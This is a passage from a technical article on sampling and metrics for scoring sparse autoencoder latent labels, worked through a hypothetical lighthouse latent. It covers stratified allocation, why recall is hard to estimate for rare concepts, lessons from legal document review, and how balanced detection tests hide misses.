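That last guarantee doesn't hold when we draw equal numbers of passages from bands of unequal size. With 20 passages from each of the five equal-width intervals, the reweighted estimate for the lighthouse latent has a standard error of 5.4 points, which is worse than a plain uniform sample, because only 20 of the 100 judgements go to the weakest interval, where 6,000 of the 10,000 passages lie. In one of Kumar and Raj's three datasets, taking equal numbers from each band also increased the variance under every way of forming the bands except equal-sized ones. In another, the same policy with bands formed by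 clustering cut the number of labels needed for an average error of one percentage point from 284 to 118.

The best allocation for a fixed number of judgements takes more passages from bands that are large or mixed:

**nₖ = n × Wₖ√(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) ÷ Σ Wⱼ√(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))**

The sum in the denominator runs over all the bands. In the lighthouse example, the formula would allocate about four of 100 passages to the strongest decile, where nearly all the passages are about lighthouses, 15 to the fourth, where half are, and six to the weakest. The standard error would fall from 3.6 points to 3.4. With the five equal-width intervals, it would fall more, from 5.4 points to 3.6, and about 60 of the passages would come from the weakest interval.

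The formula requires the precision in each band, which is what we are trying to find out. Kumar and Raj suggest judging a few items from every band first and using the results to allocate the rest. They also tried updating the allocation after every small batch, which lowered the variance by a further 5% to 18%. However, small first samples can mislead. Ten passages from the lighthouse latent's weakest decile would contain no lighthouse about two times in three. The estimated variance there would then be zero, and the formula would allocate no more passages to that decile. Setting a minimum number of passages for each band prevents this. With deciles, though, the possible gain from unequal allocation is so small that taking equal numbers from each is a sensible default.

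A good overall estimate does not guarantee a good estimate for each band. With ten passages, the estimate for the fourth decile alone has a standard error of 16 points. At this sample size, precision-by-decile curves are therefore mostly noise for a single latent, but they are reliable as averages over hundreds of latents.

### Choosing passages to write the label

All of this applies to the passages used to test a label. The passages used to write the label are chosen separately, and any method that leads to a good label is acceptable because there is no estimate to bias at that stage.

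Paulo and colleagues used their set of more than 500 latents to compare three ways of choosing examples for the labelling model: taking the strongest examples, sampling uniformly from the firing passages, or sampling from each quantile of activation. They then tested every label on the decile-based test set described earlier. The table gives median scores. The "embedding" score comes from a small model that ranks passages by their similarity to the label, as a search engine ranks pages against a query.

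| Examples used to write the label | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Uniform sample | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Sample from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (a random label) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels written from examples across the whole range did better on fuzzing and detection, while labels written from the strongest examples had higher embedding scores. These differences are small compared with the variation between latents. With quantile examples, for instance, the middle half of the latents had fuzzing scores from 0.69 to 0.87. Showing the labelling model forty examples instead of ten raised the median fuzzing score by 0.03, about as much as switching from the strongest examples to either alternative.

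However, as noted, labels from the strongest examples exclude non-firing passages better but miss more of the weak firings. These medians don't show that difference because the two effects partly cancel in an average. In the detector convention, these narrow labels give a latent lower precision, because it fires on many passages that the label doesn't cover, and higher recall, because few passages fit the label without making it fire.

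Two latents show how either method can fail. The first responded to "buffer" and related words. Given its strongest examples, the labelling model produced a label about buffers as things that separate or protect. Given examples from the whole range, it produced a broader label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The narrow label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the broad label scored 0.95 and 0.93. The broad label more accurately describes when this latent fires. But it combines senses that share little except their spelling, so its high scores are not evidence that the latent represents a single idea.

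For the second latent, which was about food, the result was reversed. The strongest examples led to a label about eating, serving and storing food, which scored 0.89 on both tests. The label from the whole range was about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and it scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely above a random label. The test set covered all ten deciles, so the food label must have fitted many of the weaker firings too. The labelling model had apparently missed the food pattern in the more varied examples, so the low score reflects a bad label rather than an incoherent latent.

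EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, had reached a similar conclusion in earlier experiments on GPT-2. It compared labels written from the top 10, 20 or 40 examples with labels written from random samples of the top 200, from random samples of all the examples where the latent fired, and from a mixture. Labels from the top examples were too narrow, while those from the whole distribution worked better on weak activations. EleutherAI reasoned that scores should be higher when the examples used to write and test labels come from the same distribution. This is plausible, and it means that the ranking of labelling methods depends partly on the test, since a test on strong activations alone would favour labels written from strong activations.

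The passages used to write a label must stay out of the test set, but removing them can bias the estimate. Zhang and Wang reserve each latent's 20 strongest passages for the labelling model and test on the rest. This hardly matters for a latent that fires on 10,000 passages, but they accept latents that fire on as few as 80, where the reserved passages are a quarter of the total. Suppose 32 of those 80 passages contain the concept, a precision of 40%, and that these include all of the top 20. Only 12 of the remaining 60 passages contain the concept, so the estimated precision would be 20%. One solution is to divide the documents at random into two halves before choosing any examples, then pick the strongest examples from one half to write the label and draw a uniform or decile sample from the other to test it.

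### What current pipelines do

EleutherAI usually samples by decile. The GPT-2 experiments used five firing passages per decile for detection and seven for fuzzing, and Paulo and colleagues raised this to ten. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, describes an EleutherAI fuzzing score that also uses passages from different quantiles. EleutherAI's software library, Delphi, divides passages into a set for writing labels and a set for testing them. Delphi reports F1 scores and a count of each kind of right and wrong answer, according to its documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*. With equal numbers from each decile, the share of firing passages that the judge accepts estimates precision without reweighting. The F1 score does need reweighting, since it also depends on how many non-firing passages are in the test set.

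*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how *SAEBench* samples text for each latent. *SAEBench* takes the 12 windows of text with the strongest activations, samples seven of the remaining windows with probability proportional to activation, and adds ten random windows. The labelling model is given ten of the strongest windows and five of the weighted ones. The other two strongest and two weighted windows join the ten random ones in a test set of 14, and the score is the judge's plain accuracy on that set. A latent counts as firing on a window if its activation there exceeds 1% of its maximum.

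For the lighthouse latent, the two strongest windows would almost certainly mention lighthouses, and each of the two weighted ones would do so with a probability of 66%, so on average 3.3 of the four firing windows would fit the label. If all four came from a uniform sample, only 1.6 would. A judge who recognised every lighthouse would score about 95% on the first test set and 83% on the uniform one, and the ten random windows raise both scores. Reweighting would not make so small a sample reliable, because the two strongest windows represent almost none of the firing passages and the estimate would depend on the other two.

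The benchmark is meant to compare whole autoencoders, each by its average score over 1,000 latents. Averaging removes most of the random error in the individual scores but leaves the bias, so an autoencoder whose latents often fire weakly on unrelated text could score nearly as well as one whose latents don't.

The mixture is still in use. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to diffusion language models, which generate text by gradually filling in or refining a whole passage. It tests up to 1,000 latents per autoencoder on strongest, activation-weighted and random windows and, like *SAEBench*, reports plain accuracy without reweighting. Some new work doesn't sample the weaker firings at all. *ScopeSAE* (2026) chooses 100 latents at random for each method it compares, but shows GPT-4o only the contexts that activate each latent most strongly, and GPT-4o uses these contexts both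 to write a description and to give a score. The paper checks GPT-4o's ratings against those of human annotators. This is a useful test of the judge, but it can't detect a problem with the sample, because people who read the same top contexts would be misled in the same way.

Other recent papers make more use of activation strength. Paulo and Belrose report their intruder test's accuracy for each decile as well as the average, so a reader can see at which activation levels a latent stops making sense. Zhang and Wang ask the judge to rank three examples with low, medium and high activation, given only the label. They validated this test on 80 synthetic latents by comparing each correct label with a false one that swapped the high and medium activations. The ranking test scored the correct label higher for all 80 latents, while yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22. Yes-or-no scoring can't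 detect this error because both labels cover the same passages where the latent fires.

However, ranking accuracy does not estimate precision, and the test is limited to latents that fire often. Zhang and Wang typically search 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens each (50 batches of 32) and require the latent to fire on at least 80 of them. So a latent must fire on at least 5% of sequences to qualify, 50 times the lighthouse latent's firing rate.

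## Why recall is hard to estimate for rare concepts

Judging a hundred firing passages, ten from each decile of activation, usually estimates the lighthouse latent's precision to within seven percentage points. Even judging every firing passage would not give its recall, which depends on both the 4,000 lighthouse passages where the latent fires (the hits) and the 4,000 where it does not (the misses). Recall would be 100% with no misses and about 1% with 400,000, but the firing passages would look the same in both cases. The misses are scattered among 9,990,000 non-firing passages, so a judge who reads those at random will find only about one miss in every 2,500.

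The simplest design is a uniform sample from the whole corpus. The judge marks the passages that contain a lighthouse, and the estimate of recall is the share of those passages on which the latent fires. But a sample of 1,000 passages would contain only 0.8 lighthouse passages on average. In 45% of samples there would be none, so recall could not be calculated. A sample with exactly one would give an estimate of either 0% or 100%.

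Suppose we want to estimate recall to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If recall is near 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), where n is the number of lighthouse passages in the sample, so we need about 96 of them. Only one passage in 1,250 mentions a lighthouse, so the judge would have to read about 120,000 passages to find that many.

We can halve the judging by sampling firing and non-firing passages separately, since we already know which are which. A few hundred firing passages give a good estimate of precision, and therefore of the number of hits. Estimating the number of misses well enough for the same 10-point margin on recall takes about 60,000 non-firing passages, which is still hundreds of times as many as we need to estimate precision.

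Content moderation has the same asymmetry. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, discuss how social media platforms could report the precision and recall of their automated filters under EU law. Platforms can estimate precision from a random sample of removed posts, but to estimate recall they have to search the posts that stayed up. If 1 in 100 of those posts breaks the rules, estimating that share to within 20% of its value takes about 9,500 labels. If 1 in 1,000 does, it takes about 96,000 labels, or 384,000 for a margin of 10%.

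### When the sample contains no misses

The lighthouse latent misses half of all lighthouse passages. A researcher with a smaller budget who reads 1,000 non-firing passages would still find no lighthouse 67% of the time, and might conclude that the latent misses nothing.

To see how much such a sample does prove, let q be the share of non-firing passages that contain the concept. The chance of finding none in n random draws is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

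**(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3, and q ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − q) ≈ −q for small q. The result is known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had seen no cases of a complication and might otherwise report a risk of zero.

If a sample of 1,000 non-firing passages contains no misses, q could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 30,000 misses among all 9,990,000 non-firing passages. With 4,000 hits, recall could then be as low as about 12%. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes, taking the number of hits as known.

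| Non-firing passages read, no misses found | Misses still possible | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300,000 | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 12% |
| 7,500 | 4,000 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 67,500 | 444 | 90% |
| 142,500 | 210 | 95% |

Paulo and colleagues use 100 non-firing passages per latent, which is enough to compare one label with another. A sample of that size would be too small to show that the lighthouse latent's recall in the corpus is above 1.3%.

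Even a very good latent would often fail the stricter tests in the table. A latent with 4,000 hits and a true recall of 95% has about 210 misses, and a sample of 67,500 non-firing passages would include at least one miss 76% of the time. The latent would need a recall of about 97.5% to have an even chance of a sample with no misses.

When the sample does contain a miss, the estimate is too low. One miss in 1,000 sampled passages scales up to an estimated 9,990 in the corpus, which puts recall at 29%, and two misses put it at 17%. No sample of this size can produce an estimate near the true 50%. The average over many samples would be about 76%, because every sample without a miss gives an estimate of 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, calculated a milder case of this bias for a document search with a true recall of 25%. With 100 documents sampled from those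 the search retrieved and 100 from those it did not, the estimates averaged 31%.

Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own system and report only the point estimate have a perverse incentive to use a small sample, because it is less likely to turn up a miss. With a sample of 100 non-firing passages, the lighthouse latent would appear to have perfect recall 96% of the time.

### The discard pile in document retrieval

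Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of millions, and software helps to find them. Reviewers then sample the discard pile, the documents the software didn't select, to see what it missed. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) uses the legal term "elusion" for the share of that pile that is relevant.

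A latent can have low elusion and still miss half of the passages about a rare concept. The lighthouse latent's elusion is only 0.04%, but 0.04% of 9,990,000 passages is about 4,000, which is as many as the latent finds.

The standard sample sizes in legal work make this mistake more likely. A sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number among practitioners. For the lighthouse latent, that margin would be about 200,000 non-firing passages, or 50 times the number of misses. A sample of 2,399 would contain no misses 38% of the time.

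Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, criticise vendors who describe samples of 385 and 2,400 documents as having margins of error of 5% and 2%. They argue that the margin for recall is several times larger, so these samples may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success. The advertised margin applies to a proportion estimated from the whole sample, whereas recall is estimated only from the relevant documents in it. A random sample of 2,400 passages from the lighthouse corpus would contain about two relevant passages.

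Under a common legal procedure called "accept on zero", reviewers stop if a sample of the discard pile contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they use the sample to retrain the software, continue the search and test again. Lewis and his co-authors object that each new test is another chance to pass by luck, since reviewers are most likely to stop when a sample happens to look better than the pile it came from. A researcher would have the same problem if they drew a new sample of 1,000 for the lighthouse latent whenever the last one contained a miss. The chance of getting a sample with no misses would rise from 67% on the first try to 89% within two tries and 96% within three.

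Screening many latents has a similar effect. Of 1,000 latents with only 12% recall and as many hits as the lighthouse latent, about 50 would pass a single test on 1,000 passages. A list of the latents that passed would therefore include some very poor ones, and the 95% guarantee would not apply to each entry.

### Which intervals keep their coverage

A point estimate this unstable needs an interval around it. A 95% interval keeps its stated coverage if, over many repeated samples, 95% of the intervals contain the true value. Webber tested nine ways of calculating such an interval for recall, when the evaluator samples the retrieved and unretrieved documents separately. The simulations covered three settings, each with 1,000 imaginary searches and 1,000 samples from each search:

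- a broad range of collections, with between 2% and 80% of documents relevant
- large legal collections, with between 0.3% and 11.5% relevant
- small collections of 1,000 to 10,000 documents, from which the samples took a large share

| Method | Broad | Legal | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive binomial | 90% | 70% | 93% |
| Normal approximation | 94% | 86% | 93% |
| Normal, adding one to each count | 95% | 90% | 95% |
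| Normal, adding two to each count | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Koopman (ratio of two proportions) | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Beta | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Beta-binomial (three versions) | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The naive binomial interval performed worst in the legal setting, which is the closest of the three to a rare concept. It treats all the relevant documents in the combined sample as equal draws from one population and uses the usual standard error for a proportion, √(recall × (1 − recall) ÷ n). This is correct for a uniform sample of the whole collection, but not when the two piles have different sampling rates, because a relevant document from the thinly sampled pile then represents many more documents than one from the other pile.

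Suppose a judge reads 500 of the lighthouse latent's firing passages and 5,000 of its non-firing ones, and finds 200 hits and two misses. Each hit represents 20 passages and each miss represents 1,998, so the estimated recall is 50%, which is correct. The naive formula uses n = 202 and gives an interval of 43% to 57%. But almost all the uncertainty comes from the two misses. If the judge had found one miss, the estimate would have been 67%, and with three it would have been 40%. The naive interval contains the true value only when the judge finds exactly two misses, which happens about 27% of the time.

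The normal approximation accounts for the different sampling rates, but it assumes that the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the sample contains hits but no misses, the approximation also estimates the variance of the miss count as zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

Webber recommends a beta-binomial interval. It starts with a vague prior distribution for the number of relevant documents in each pile, equivalent to having already seen half a relevant document and half an irrelevant one. The sample updates both distributions. The method then draws 40,000 pairs of plausible totals, calculates recall for each pair and reports the middle 95% of the results. For the 200 hits and two misses, this gives roughly 24% to 83%. The interval is wide because two misses provide little information. If the sample contains no misses, Webber sets the upper end to 100%, and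 the lower end in this example would be about 44%.

The lighthouse corpus has a prevalence of 0.08%, which is outside the range that Webber simulated. The interval would still work well in this example, because it contains 50% whenever the judge finds five or fewer misses, which happens about 98% of the time.

The choice of interval method also matters with real data. In a 2009 legal search competition, one team had an estimated recall of 78%. The normal approximation gave an interval from 49% to 107%, but recall cannot exceed 100%, and this team's had to be lower because the evaluators knew of relevant documents it had missed. The beta-binomial interval was 45% to 93%.

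In Webber's calculations for a budget of 5,000 judgements, giving 20% to the retrieved documents and 80% to the rest came close to the narrowest interval for recall in most cases, though it left fewer judgements for precision. Lighthouse misses are much rarer than the relevant documents in those examples, and the best split for recall would give the firing passages only about 2% of the judgements.

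### Recall from an independent prevalence figure

We can avoid the search for misses if we already know how common the concept is. Rearranging the identity from the first section gives

**recall = precision × firing rate ÷ prevalence**

The firing rate is exact and precision is fairly cheap to estimate. For the lighthouse latent, 40% × 0.1% ÷ 0.08% is 50%.

Prevalence is sometimes known. If a label is a token pattern, a program can count every match. In synthetic data such as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, the researchers choose how often each of 16,384 concepts occurs. People may also have annotated a whole corpus for another purpose. Wei and colleagues used an archive of 1.7 million online comments, of which human annotators had marked about 100,000 as toxic. A simple keyword filter removed 57,000 comments with a precision of 58%, so it caught about 33,000 toxic ones, a recall of 33%.

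If prevalence has to be estimated from a new random sample, this approach no longer reduces the number of judgements needed. Estimating the lighthouse prevalence to within 20% takes about 120,000 judgements, as many as estimating recall directly from a uniform sample. Legal reviewers call this approach the "countdown method", and Lewis and colleagues describe it as "seriously flawed". It ignores sampling error and can produce a recall estimate above 100%. In 10,000 passages from the lighthouse corpus, a judge would find eight lighthouse passages on average. About 4% of the time, the judge would find three or fewer, which would make the estimated recall at least 133%.

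Estimated recall is inversely proportional to estimated prevalence. If the prevalence estimate is 20% too high, the lighthouse latent's estimated recall is 42% instead of 50%, and if it is 20% too low, 62.5%. The same relative error in the estimated number of misses changes recall less, because misses are only part of the denominator. Estimated recall would be 45% if the number of misses were 20% too high and 56% if it were 20% too low.

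This difference grows as recall rises. Wei and colleagues estimated what share of personal attacks moderators had removed from several Reddit forums. In a legal advice forum, 1.5% of the comments still visible were attacks, with a 95% interval of 1.25% to 1.75%. The number of attacks the moderators missed was therefore uncertain by 17% either way, but the interval for recall was only 81% to 86%, around an estimate of 84%.

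However, that estimate is an upper limit, because the researchers could not read the removed comments and assumed they were all attacks. If only half were, recall would be about 72%. Errors in precision therefore affect recall too. Someone who took the lighthouse latent's precision from its top 20 passages would calculate a recall of 100% × 0.1% ÷ 0.08%, or 125%. Recall can't exceed 100%, so they could tell that one of the inputs was wrong. But for a concept with a prevalence of 0.2%, the same mistake would give a plausible 50% instead of the correct 20%.

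The prevalence figure also has to refer to the same corpus, passage length and definition of the concept. A count of web pages that mention lighthouses would be too high for short passages, since most passages on those pages may be about something else. If a more lenient judge had counted 16,000 lighthouse passages instead of 8,000, the calculated recall would have halved for the same latent.

### Latents that rarely fire

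Paulo and colleagues ran their 131,000-latent autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text, and an average of 30% of the latents in each layer fired no more than 200 times. That text would make about 312,000 passages of 32 tokens. The lighthouse latent would fire on about 310 of them, so nearly a third of the latents were even rarer.

On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, the share fell to 15%. In a smaller autoencoder with 16,000 latents, the share was about 10% on the original web text. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger autoencoder had learned more latents specific to its training data.

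Larger autoencoders also have rarer latents. If exactly 50 latents fire on each token, the average firing rate is 50 divided by the number of latents, so four times as many latents means a quarter of the rate. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, shows lower firing rates in its wider autoencoders. Even in successful training runs, about 10% of latents did not fire once in 100,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithms of the firing rates roughly follow a bell curve. The typical latent therefore fires less often than the average, because a minority of frequent latents raises the average.

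Rare firing makes recall more expensive to establish. If r is the level of recall we want to demonstrate, the number of non-firing passages we must read without finding a miss is approximately

**n ≈ 3r ÷ ((1 − r) × precision × firing rate)**

For the lighthouse latent and r = 90%, this gives the 67,500 in the table. A latent that had the same precision but fired a tenth as often would need 675,000.

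A larger corpus supplies more firing passages, which helps with precision when a latent has fired only a few dozen times. But misses are just as rare among the non-firing passages, so the judge has to read as many as before to find one. Sharing one random sample among all the latents doesn't help much either, because the judge still has to check each passage against every label. At 67,500 passages per latent, an autoencoder with 131,000 latents would take nearly 9 billion judgements. Recall estimates for rare concepts therefore usually depend on deliberately finding or writing passages that contain the concept, or on narrowing the search with a classifier that takes little compute.

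## How balanced test sets distort the scores

Published tests of labels usually show the judge between a dozen and a few hundred passages per latent, and they include far more firing passages than a random draw would. In a balanced test set, about half the passages are firing ones. The lighthouse latent fires on one passage in a thousand, so a balanced set contains 500 times the corpus's share of firing passages. The resulting score depends heavily on the latent's precision and hardly at all on its recall.

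### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

In the detection test of Paulo and colleagues, the judge reads a label and five shuffled passages, and answers 1 for each passage that fits the label and 0 for each that doesn't. In one worked example from the prompt, the label is about positions in American football, and the judge should accept a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The full test has 40 batches, which together contain 100 passages on which the latent fires and 100 random passages on which it doesn't. The score is the share of correct answers.

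Fuzzing works the same way, except that some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the label. The marks are on the tokens where the latent fires in some passages and on the wrong tokens in others. The two tests can give the same label very different scores. One latent fired on "is" in phrases such as "this is needed because", and its label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the judge recognised the marked verbs, but 0.43 on detection, because it was too vague about which passages would make the latent fire.

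Both tests take less compute than simulation, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced in 2023 to score labels for neurons in GPT-2. In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the unit will activate on each token of a passage. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In the usual "top-and-random" test set, half the passages came from the unit's strongest activations and half were drawn at random. Simulating hundreds of passages per unit took a lot of compute, and a small random sample might contain no strong activations.

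### How the test set hides the misses

Let t be the share of firing passages that contain the concept, f the share of non-firing passages that contain it, and φ the firing rate. Hits then make up tφ of the corpus, and misses make up f(1 − φ). Recall is the hits divided by the hits and misses together:

**recall = tφ ÷ (tφ + f(1 − φ))**

For the lighthouse latent, t is 40%, φ is 0.1% and f is 4,000 out of 9,990,000, or about 0.04%. Hits and misses each make up 0.04% of the corpus, so recall is 50%.

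A balanced test set keeps t and f the same on average but sets φ to 50%, so the formula reduces to t ÷ (t + f), which is 99.9%. In a set of 100 firing and 100 non-firing passages, the judge would find an average of 40 hits and 0.04 misses, so the latent would usually appear to have perfect recall.

The detection score is the average of the judge's accuracy on the two halves. A perfect judge accepts 40% of the firing passages and rejects 99.96% of the others, so its score is 70%. If the firing half came from the 100 strongest activations instead of every decile, the score would be close to 100%. The table keeps precision at 40% and varies the number of misses in the corpus.

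| Misses in the corpus | Average misses in 100 non-firing passages | Detection score | Recall within the test set | Recall in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 400 | 0.004 | 70.0% | 99.99% | 91% |
| 4,000 | 0.04 | 70.0% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 40,000 | 0.4 | 69.8% | 99.0% | 9% |
| 400,000 | 4 | 68.0% | 90.9% | 1% |

Recall falls from 100% to 1% while the detection score falls by two points. The score is close to (1 + t) ÷ 2, where t is precision, so precisions from 0% to 100% correspond to scores from about 0.5 to 1. A latent with a detection score of 0.74, the median for the better labelling methods, has a precision of about 48% if the judge rejects every non-firing passage. If the judge accepts some of those passages, precision is higher by the share it accepts.

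F1 changes too, because it combines precision with recall. For the lighthouse latent, it is 57% on the balanced set and 44% in the corpus. The formula can convert any balanced result into corpus recall, but only if f is known to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, and 100 non-firing passages are too few to estimate it that precisely.

Plain accuracy on a uniform sample of the corpus would be no better, because passages with neither a lighthouse nor a firing dominate both accuracy and specificity. The lighthouse label and a label that fitted no passage would both score 99.90%. Balancing the test set removes this problem but makes misses almost undetectable.

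The label test in *SAEBench* is a partly balanced version of detection, with four firing passages and ten random ones. A judge who always answered "does not fire" would score about 71%, so 75% is a poor score. A useless label and a perfect one are only about 29 points apart. This may be one reason automated label scores often do not clearly separate autoencoder designs, a problem the benchmark's paper mentions.

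### Which metrics notice a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by damaging correct labels and checking whether the scores fell. Each label is a list recording whether the concept is present in each input. The "missing labels" test deletes half of the positive entries at random, which imitates a label that is too specific. The "extra labels" test adds positive entries at random until there are twice as many, which imitates a label that is too general. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in every version of both tests.

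Here is what the same damage would do to the scores of the lighthouse label over the whole corpus:

| Metric | Correct label | Half the entries deleted | Entries doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Balanced accuracy | 69.98% | 59.99% | 69.96% |
| F1 | 44% | 29% | 31% |
| Correlation | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on firing passages and accuracy on non-firing ones, which is what a detection test with random non-firing passages estimates. Doubling the label's entries adds about 8,000 false alarms and lowers F1 by 14 points. Balanced accuracy falls by only 0.02 points because the false alarms are spread over nearly ten million non-firing passages.

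The researchers ran both tests on simulated units and on real ones, which were neurons and linear probes (directions trained to detect a known concept) from image and language models. The simulated units matched their concepts perfectly and fired on between 0.01% and about 50% of inputs. The table gives the percentage of units for which each metric detected the damage. It uses the detector convention for precision and recall, which swaps the paper's names for them.

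| Metric | Missing, real | Missing, simulated | Extra, real | Extra, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | 46 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 24 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99 | 100 | 54 | 60 |
| AUROC | 95 | 100 | 59 | 60 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88 | 100 | 60 | 44 |
| Rank correlation | 64 | 67 | 49 | 44 |
| Rank correlation, top-and-random | 80 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
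| **F1** | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Intersection over union** | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Correlation** | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Cosine similarity** | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| **AUPRC** | 96 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

The five metrics in bold pass. Intersection over union is the number of hits divided by the number of passages that have the concept, make the unit fire, or both. It always ranks labels in the same order as F1. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for accepting a passage changes. Cosine similarity passes, but the paper advises caution because its ability to pick out correct labels collapsed when the researchers added a constant to every activation.

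Three of the other five metrics compare inputs that have the concept with inputs that lack it, and all three fail the missing-labels test. The results for the remaining two were inconclusive.

AUROC fails for the same reason as balanced accuracy, and the two are equal when the judge only answers yes or no. AUROC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen firing passage higher than a randomly chosen non-firing one, with ties counting as half. Every comparison uses one passage of each kind, so AUROC doesn't depend on how common firing is. This is often convenient, but recall does depend on the firing rate, as the conversion formula shows.

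If a simulated unit matches its concept perfectly and fires on a fraction φ of inputs, doubling the label's entries lowers balanced accuracy by φ ÷ (2(1 − φ)). The drop is about 0.056 when the unit fires on 10% of inputs, 0.005 at 1% and 0.0005 at 0.1%. F1 falls by a third at every firing rate. The 60% in the table therefore averages complete success at the three highest firing rates and complete failure at the two lowest, 0.1% and 0.01%. The paper did not test any latents, but many of them fire this rarely, and the arithmetic is the same for any kind of unit.

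Correlation passes on a uniform sample because it is sensitive to both kinds of error. For a rare concept and a yes-or-no latent, it is roughly the square root of the product of precision and recall. For the top-and-random samples, the researchers drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. On these samples, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of real units and 44% of simulated ones. The detection rate for simulated units fell from 100% for those that fired on about half of all inputs to 23% at a firing rate of 1% and 3% at 0.1%.

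For the lighthouse latent, the 25 strongest passages would almost certainly all mention lighthouses, and 25 random passages would usually neither mention lighthouses nor make the latent fire, so the correlation would usually be 1. Doubling the label's entries would affect one of the random passages, and so could change the score, in only about 2% of samples. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for labels with very high simulation scores.

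To address the objection that real labels don't go wrong at random, the researchers repeated the extra-labels test on an image classifier, replacing each class with the next broader category in a standard dictionary of word meanings. They call the results "essentially identical", and the same metrics passed. But balanced accuracy detected 65% of the broader categories and none of the random additions, while AUROC detected 52% of the broader categories and 17% of the random additions. This is probably because a broader category often more than doubles the number of positive entries. In a separate test, tripling the entries instead of doubling them raised balanced accuracy's success rate from 24% to 64%. Balanced scores penalise labels that are much too broad, but they rarely detect smaller errors of the same kind.

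### Can balanced scores still rank labels?

Choosing the better of two labels may not require the corpus rates. Balanced tests are also cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that, with 100 passages per latent and Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, detection costs $588 per 100,000 latents and fuzzing $676. Simulation costs $3,600 in its cheaper form and $18,700 in the form that works with commercial models.

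Real labels score far higher on detection than randomly assigned ones, so the scores do carry information. When people rated how well 81 labels described particular passages, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with detection scores and 0.69 with fuzzing scores. However, agreement about individual passages provides little evidence about the passages a latent misses.

Oikarinen and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They took units with known concepts, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, and scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label. They then measured how reliably each metric ranked the correct pairings above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0. F1 scored 0.81 and balanced accuracy 0.80, so balancing the two halves did little harm to the ranking. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, but only 0.66 on top-and-random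 samples, so filling one half with the strongest activations did much more harm.

Balanced scores perform better on that test than they would in many practical comparisons. The wrong candidates included the correct labels of all the other units, and most metrics can distinguish a neuron for one kind of object from a neuron for something unrelated. Comparing a narrow label with a broad one is harder. Suppose the alternative to "lighthouses" is "the coast", which fits 100,000 passages in the corpus, including 6,000 of the 10,000 on which the latent fires.

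| | "Lighthouses" | "The coast" |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40% | 60% |
| Recall | 50% | 6% |
| Detection score | 70% | 80% |
| F1 in the corpus | 44% | 11% |

"The coast" scores ten points higher on detection, although the latent fires on only 6% of the passages that fit this label. Adding more test passages would make the gap clearer but wouldn't correct it, because the problem comes from the proportions of the test set. Balanced scores are reasonable for discarding useless labels or for comparing labels of similar breadth for the same latent, but they are a poor guide to how general a label should be.

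### Harder negatives

Random non-firing passages, often called negatives, are also too easy. Suppose the lighthouse latent's 4,000 misses were all in novels. "Lighthouses in non-fiction" would then be a better label, but the judge would almost never see a lighthouse from a novel among 100 random negatives. Paulo and colleagues make the same point about individual words. Random negatives rarely contain the word a latent responds to, so they can't show whether it fires on that word everywhere or only in certain contexts. They suggest using similar latents, whose decoder directions are almost the same, to find counterexamples.

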